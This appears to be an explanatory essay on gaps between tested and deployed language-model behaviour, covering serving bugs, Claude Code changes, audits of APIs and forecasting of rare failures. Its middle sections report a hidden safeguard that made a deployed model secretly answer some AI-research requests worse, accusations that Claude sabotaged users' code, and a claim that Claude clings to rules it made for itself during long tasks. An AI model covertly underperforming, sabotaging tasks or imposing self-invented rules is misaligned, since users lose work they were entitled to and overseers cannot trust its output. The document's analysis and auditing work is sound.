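The share of affected users was higher. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small error rate can affect that many users because people send many messages. At a steady rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual requests were not independent, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. As a result, some users had a long run of poor answers and others noticed nothing.

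### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the change by hand, and releases it to a small group. These checks did not reveal the degradation users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A response with a Thai word in the middle can still get full marks on a benchmark that grades only the final answer, if the rest is correct.

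Averages can also hide a rare fault. Suppose misrouted requests scored 10 points lower on some benchmark. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average would fall by 0.08 points, far less than the usual variation between runs. With 16% misrouted, it would fall by 1.6 points, but only if the benchmark's requests were routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors.

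User complaints were no clearer, because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so together the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples. When complaints surged on August 29, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

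### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next wave of complaints was about Claude Code, in which a model edits files and runs commands through a series of tool calls. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API, which other companies' programs use to access the models, was unaffected.

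| Change | In force | Models | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits (no figures) |
| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | None published |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models |

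The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Budget forcing does this by inserting text into the trace, whereas Claude Code sends a parameter with each request. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Anthropic expected a small loss of quality, explained the change in an in-product message, and let users switch back. But most users kept the default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The default is now high for most models and one level above high for Opus 4.7.

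Anthropic chose to delete earlier reasoning, but the change had a fault. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so its reasons for each edit are available on later turns. To save computation, Anthropic also stores intermediate results for recent conversations. These expire when a session has been idle for a while, and the servers must then process the whole conversation again. To reduce that processing, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning a single time, after an hour of inactivity.

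Because of a programming error, the deletion happened on every later turn, so each request kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message during a tool call, even the reasoning from the current task was lost. Claude then had to continue from a list of its actions without the reasons for them, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing stored results, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast.

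Delethink showed that deleting old reasoning need not be harmful, but it keeps a fixed amount of recent text for the model to work from. The bug in Claude Code could remove the model's reasons for work still in progress.

The error got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. When they later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code along with the other code it depended on, only Opus 4.7 found the error.

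The third change was an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a company places before the user's first message. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. The instruction was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail.

Several weeks of testing showed no loss. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed the 3% drop. It is unclear whether the figure is in percentage points. A single bad result among many evaluations could be chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely. The model may do some of its reasoning in the text between tool calls. If so, the limit would do harm for the same reason as a JSON schema with no field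 for reasoning.

In its April 23 post, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every future change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to be more gradual in introducing changes that might reduce quality. It also said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it never intentionally degrades its models.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

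Less than seven weeks later, on June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it had set up to give worse answers to certain requests. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model available only to selected partners, but adds safeguards for general use. If a classifier detects a request about a sensitive subject in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, for example, an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

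Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining systems or designing machine learning chips, differently. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic wrote in the original system card, its technical description of the model, that the safeguards for them "will not be visible to the user". Willison's blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) preserves the original wording.

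The system card listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a program adds to the network's activations to change its output in a chosen way. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a program can switch on for selected requests. All three can work without affecting the model's behaviour on other requests, so tests on ordinary requests would not reveal them.

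Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, for instance, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests.

Making a model perform worse in a controlled way was also difficult. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguard as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model. The version released to users did not increase the measures of distress.

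### Why Anthropic hid it, and why it stopped

Anthropic said it limited these requests because it feared that Fable 5 would help other companies build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but without enforcement, the companies most willing to break those terms would benefit most. Anthropic gave a separate reason for hiding the limit.

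Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes a company statement explaining why the safeguard was hidden. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so Anthropic would need time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard could be ready sooner and cover a narrower set of requests, with very few false positives.

This argument is somewhat persuasive, since anyone who sees a refusal can reword the request and try again. But hiding the safeguard makes false positives much worse for the people they affect. A researcher who gets a subtly bad answer instead of a visible refusal won't know to use another model, and may spend days looking for the mistake in their own work.

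Researchers objected strongly to the approach. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called it "shockingly hostile". Fortune (2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier development but everyone else should be able to.

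On June 10, a day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said in a statement to Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

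Anthropic's apps now send flagged requests to the latest Opus model and show the user which model answered. For flagged requests through the API, the default is a refusal with a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer instead.

A visible fallback also affects results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard handed the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. If those attempts had matched Opus 4.8's average and the others had matched Mythos 5's, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. Its actual score may be lower because of chance, because the flagged tasks were harder, or because Opus 4.8 does worse when continuing another model's work.

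### Specifications for whole systems

Anthropic trains its models to follow Claude's constitution, a document that describes how they should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, and should not secretly underperform. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly steered Claude in the opposite direction. The model's weights could fully conform to the constitution while the system built around them violated it.

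Forethought worries more about undisclosed interventions. A company could make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or make an impartial one favour a government, by switching on a modification whenever a classifier detects the subject. It could limit the change to one political party or a single person and withdraw it quickly. Such a change would be much easier to hide than a new training target, and once a company had the tools, a government could press it to use them.

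Forethought therefore proposes that companies write specifications for the whole system, including classifiers, prompts and any other changes during generation, or state that their existing specifications apply to every deployment. It also suggests that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions. Employees would then have a clear standard for reporting violations.

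A pledge against undisclosed interventions would not alone have ruled out the Fable 5 safeguard, because Anthropic did disclose it, deep in a long document. Forethought anticipates this and asks for prominent disclosure. Anthropic's point about probing is a more serious problem, but a company could state which subjects trigger an intervention and what the intervention does without publishing the classifier's exact rules. Forethought admits that such promises give only weak protection until outsiders can verify them.

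According to the system card, Anthropic's main alignment assessment tested Mythos 5 alone, without the added safeguards. The company also ran about 440 additional test sessions on Fable 5 with its misuse classifiers and fallback in place, and requests fell back to Opus in more than half of the conversations. These sessions covered only attempts at misuse, so they provide little evidence about how the full system treats legitimate research.

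A specification for the whole system would have been less useful against the faults of 2025. Nobody at Anthropic thought Claude should drop its most probable token, and a written rule against doing so would not have helped engineers find the compiler bug.

### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

In November 2026, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes a developer who compared a model trained for 24,000 steps under Claude's supervision with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. This comparison cannot distinguish sabotage from ordinary mistakes or from a difference in skill between the two systems.

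Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, gave more specific evidence. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that he published a code change, co-written by Claude Opus 5.5, that made the service ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone. He has not released the logs behind a second accusation, that Claude deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ.

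Anthropic issued no formal statement, but an employee, Edwin Arbus, replied on social media. He wrote that Claude had not been trained to sabotage work and that some of the cases looked like excessive caution, in which Claude holds too firmly to rules it made for itself during a long task. La Nación's *Programadores acusan a la IA Claude de “sabotear” su trabajo* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research during generation, and did so only in the first two days of Fable 5. If he is right, a change to generation did not cause the Keeper case. Users cannot check this from the answers alone. That would require an audit of the models Anthropic serves.

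Some of the critics relied on Claude's own admissions. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* cites a warning from Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, that a chatbot may accept blame and apologise even when its original decision was justified.

Playtech also reports that in a later model, Fable 5.2, Anthropic has limited some abilities that could speed up AI development, this time through training. Anthropic says ordinary programming is unaffected. A pledge covering only interventions during generation would not apply to this change, but a specification for the whole system would have to describe it.

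## Predicting deployed behaviour from tests run under other settings

The method an auditor uses to get answers from a deployed model can itself produce the test result. The auditor may rank four answer letters instead of letting the model write, take the most probable token where users get a randomly sampled one, or run the model on different hardware. This creates a mismatch between the test and deployment, even if the product runs exactly as its developers intended.

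### Reading the first answer letter

Multiple-choice tests are popular partly because a program can grade them without generating any text. The program shows the model a question with lettered options, gets one next-token distribution and counts the most probable letter as the answer. This is the same as masking every token except the letters and decoding greedily. Suppose a model's first token is "Sure" with probability 0.97, and A, B and C have probabilities of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.003. The test records C, but the model would almost never start its response with a letter, and its written answer might be A.

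Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first letters with written answers for six chat models. They asked 414 opinion-survey questions ten times each, with the options in a different order each time, and trained a classifier to find the choice in each written response. The two methods disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals explain much of the disagreement, since the 7B model declined to answer about half of the questions, but many disagreements did not involve a refusal. Including a sample answer of "C" in the prompt also biased the first letters, which were C about 85% of the time for the 70B model, while the written answers stayed more evenly spread.

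On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% on written answers and 34.9% on first letters. Mistral 7B v0.1 had similar scores of 52.0% and 51.2%, even though the two methods gave different answers on 15.1% of questions.

The problem persists in models newer than Llama 2, which dates from 2023. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first token was an option letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Prefilling each response with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" raised the figure to 99.3%. The table gives MMLU scores when the program considers only the option letters.

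| Model | First letter | Prompt asks for a letter only | Prefilled opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% |

Gemma 2's score more than doubled with the same weights and questions. Llama 3.1's score of 63.1% shows that a model's ranking of the letters can be quite accurate even when the model would nearly always begin its response with something else.

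Prefilling makes the first letter a better measure of a model's knowledge, but not necessarily a better predictor of its written answer. On some tests, prefilled scores were higher than free-form scores, so they would overstate the accuracy a user gets. Cappelletti and colleagues also compared overall accuracy rather than individual answers, and the Mistral result shows that this can miss many differences between individual answers.

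In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), a first-token measure and a measure based on the model's choices pointed in the same direction in all six comparisons of one kind but diverged in four of the six comparisons of another kind. *Look at the Text* (2024) found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt than first-token probabilities, and advises researchers to inspect the written answers directly. This is the only option for many products, because they don't provide the token probabilities that first-letter scoring needs. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, notes that this was true of Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

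### Forced choices about values

Researchers have also used multiple-choice tests to measure the political values of language models. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 earlier studies that gave models this test, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

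Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models at a temperature of zero, listing the options without requiring the models to choose one. Zephyr 7B and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers 75.8% of the time. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers examined, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion and 63 set out arguments for both sides, details that a forced choice discards.

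They then asked the two models that complied best when forced, Mistral 7B v0.1 and GPT-3.5, for open-ended writing about each proposition, such as a blog post. These prompts still demanded a clear stance. On 23 propositions for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5, the model agreed in most of the multiple-choice versions but disagreed in most of the open-ended ones. No proposition shifted from disagreement to agreement.

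Röttger and colleagues report that the open-ended answers were generally more right-leaning and libertarian. But every change was from agreeing to disagreeing, so the political direction of each change depends on how the test words the proposition. The models may be more likely to agree when they pick an answer from a list, whatever the subject.

Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the results. GPT-3.5's economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 when the prompt told it to "state" its opinion of the proposition instead of asking how it "perceives" it. Across ten such paraphrases, the model gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions.

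These models are also old, and Röttger and colleagues thought more thorough training might make later ones steadier. The forced format is still used, however. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on it, but warns that the results describe positions on the test rather than unconstrained political reasoning. It defends the format with evidence that models lean the same way across many questionnaires. That evidence supports using one questionnaire in place of another, but gives less reason to expect the same leaning in a blog post.

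### One greedy answer or many samples

Greedy tests record only which token ranks first, while users often receive sampled text. Suppose an answer is one of two tokens, one right and one wrong, and an update raises the probability of the right token from 0.55 to 0.95. Greedy accuracy is 100% both before and after, but a user's chance of getting the right answer rises from 55% to 95%. If the right token had a probability of 0.45, greedy accuracy would be 0%. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of misgendering by language models, derives a minimum for how often probability-based and generated answers disagree. This minimum depends on how strongly the most probable token dominates the others.

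Greedy decoding can make a reasoning model look worse than it is, by causing loops, or make a chat model look safer, by hiding the occasional sample that answers a harmful request. The effect can be far larger in diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right. In training, a program hides random tokens of a text and the model learns to restore them. To generate text, the program starts with every position hidden. At each step, the model predicts all the hidden tokens at once, and the program keeps some of the predictions and hides the rest again. This continues until no position is hidden. (The program usually keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, although training hides tokens at random, so there is a mismatch here as well.)

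The program draws the tokens of one step independently, so they can form an invalid combination. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, but a sampler that takes its first character from ".1" and its second from "1." produces "..", which is invalid.

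The test used two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and a tool-calling benchmark built from real users' requests. Each model had to write a JSON function call that exactly matched the correct one. The "Correct if valid" column gives the share of correct calls divided by the share with a valid format.

| Model and temperature | Correct | Valid format | Correct if valid | Correct with constraint |
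|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, 0 | 63.9% | 86.7% | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| Dream-7B, 1 | 22.3% | 31.2% | 71.5% | 69.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, 0 | 59.6% | 89.5% | 66.6% | 65.6% |
| LLaDA-8B, 1 | 56.6% | 84.7% | 66.8% | 63.3% |

Dream-7B's accuracy fell by two thirds when the temperature rose from 0 to 1, almost entirely because its JSON became invalid. Its valid calls were about as accurate as before. Dang and Ermon's constraint samples all positions jointly at every step from the combinations that the format allows. It restored accuracy to 69.0%, which confirms that invalid JSON caused almost all of the drop. With an efficient version of the method, generation took only 4% longer.

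LLaDA-8B lost only three points at the same temperature, so a tester could not have predicted Dream's collapse by testing a similar model. The two models use different rules for deciding which predictions to keep, but the experiment does not show whether this explains the difference.

### Greedy answers that change with the hardware

Even with greedy decoding, the same weights and prompt can give different answers on different machines. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters under 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of greedy accuracy across these configurations, in percentage points. BF16 is the coarse 16-bit format that also causes problems in reinforcement learning.

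| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Rounding changes the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding therefore chose "have" in the second configuration, and everything after it could change. Reasoning models have more opportunities to diverge because they write long traces. In BF16, over 90% of the first model's MATH500 responses diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format.

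The 9.15-point figure comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. If a fair coin decided each one, the standard deviation of the score would be 9.1 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point, even though nearly all its responses differed. Scores therefore vary most on small tests, and a gain of a few points in a single greedy run on AIME is very weak evidence that a model is better.

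Repeating a request on the same service may not give the same answer. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that other people's requests affect the size of the batch that the server processes, which can change the answer even at a temperature of zero.

Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several responses per question and reporting the average accuracy, the average length and error bars. Averaging worked well in their tests. With 64 sampled runs on AIME 2024, the standard deviation of the first model's accuracy across configurations was 0.37 points in BF16. It was higher in the 32-bit format, at 0.74 points, which suggests that sampling noise mattered more than rounding when averaging over that many runs.

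The paper that introduces LayerCast recommends 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run, although this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. LayerCast is its alternative, which stores the weights in 16 bits but computes in 32. It uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit format, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged. However, a tester can reproduce a greedy 32-bit result exactly and still learn little about a product that samples in BF16.

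### Comparing an API with reference weights

Many researchers test open models through another company's API, and that company may have compressed the weights, added a watermark or implemented a sampling setting incorrectly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical audit for such changes. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the API and to a copy of the published weights, with identical sampling settings. A program then compares each pair of responses to the same prompt and counts the positions where their characters match. If the API serves the published model, a response from the API and one from the copy should match as often as two responses from the same source.

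Let S(P,P) be the average match between two reference responses, S(Q,Q) the average between two API responses, and S(P,Q) the average between one of each. The distance, a version of a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, is

D = S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2S(P,Q)

Suppose the reference model answers a question with Y 90% of the time and N 10% of the time, while the API answers Y 60% of the time and N 40%. Two reference responses match with probability 0.82, two API responses match with probability 0.52, and a reference response matches an API response with probability 0.58. The distance D is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. A comparison under greedy decoding would find no difference, because both sources would always answer Y. The program then simulates the comparison with both sets of responses drawn from the reference model, which shows how large D can get by chance.

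In trials with known changes, the audit used 25 prompts with an average of ten responses each. It detected the compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues audited 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and eleven of the services differed from the published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the output. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI, which passed every test. The researchers disclose this and state that Together AI learned of the results only on publication.

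An auditor cannot tell from a positive result what changed or whether the model got worse. On a programming test, the distance between services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). The audit can also miss differences. The program compares one position at a time, so it could not distinguish a model that writes AA and BB equally often from one that writes AB and BA equally often. It would also miss a change confined to requests the auditor did not try, such as Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Outsiders have no weights to compare a closed model with, but they can compare the API's current responses with its earlier ones.

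Later audits balance these requirements differently. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one API response per prompt and typically 100 from the reference model. If the sources match, the API response is equally likely to take any rank among the reference responses, but computing the ranks requires the reference model's token probabilities. *DiFR* contrasts such tests, which compare whole distributions, with checks that use a shared random seed. *AgentProv* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' approach to models that use tools. It counts two responses as a match only if they come from the same prompt template and choose the same option, so with enough samples it can detect any change in how often the model chooses each tool.

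### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test that perfectly matches the deployed system can still miss a rare behaviour. If each request has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, a test of 1,000 requests will produce none 99% of the time, but 100,000 requests in deployment have about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each request by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so they study how those grow as the number of requests increases. They convert each probability p into a score:

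ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, for the riskiest requests, this score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The method fits this line to the ten highest test scores and extends it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴. Going from the riskiest 1 in 100 to the riskiest 1 in 1,000 shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast probability for the riskiest of 100,000 requests is about 1.7%, even though sampling each test request once would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour.

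Jones and colleagues tested their straight-line method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the average error in predicting the riskiest request was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

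The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, so it cannot account for a new kind of attack. It also relies on only ten values, which makes it sensitive to which requests are in the test. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword because this takes little compute, but that probability can differ from the chance of a useful harmful answer.

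Like refusals, elicitation probabilities depend on temperature and truncation, so a forecast for plain sampling doesn't apply to a product with other settings.

### What a test report must state

A reader can use a test to predict deployed behaviour only if the test report describes how the responses were generated. Eight of the 12 political studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed gave no generation parameters, and six of those very likely sampled only one response per prompt at a nonzero temperature. The table lists the details a test report needs to include.

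| Item | Details to state |
|---|---|
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-k, top-p and the order in which the program applies them; for diffusion models, also the number of steps and the rule for keeping predictions |
| Constraints | The grammar, schema or list of allowed answers, and which parts of the response it covers |
| Token limits | The limits on the trace and the answer, how many responses reached them and how the grader counted those |
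| Inserted text | The system prompt, worked examples, prefilled openings and forced endings or continuations |
| Software | The model version, inference engine, number format, hardware and batch size, and any watermark, classifier or fallback model |
| Samples | The number of questions, the responses per question, how the grader combined them and how much the runs varied |

Testers who use another company's API may not know the details of its software. They can still record the provider and date and keep the raw responses, so that someone can later check whether the service has changed. Companies can also test the production system itself, as Anthropic promised to do after its evaluations missed the faults of 2025.

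The fewer samples a test takes, the more likely it is to miss rare failures. If a model gives no harmful response in 300 independent tries, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would pass this test about 5% of the time. Results for each request matter as well as the total, because failures may be concentrated on a few requests, as they were in the tests of refusals. Anyone who finds a request on which the model always fails can get the harmful response whenever they like.
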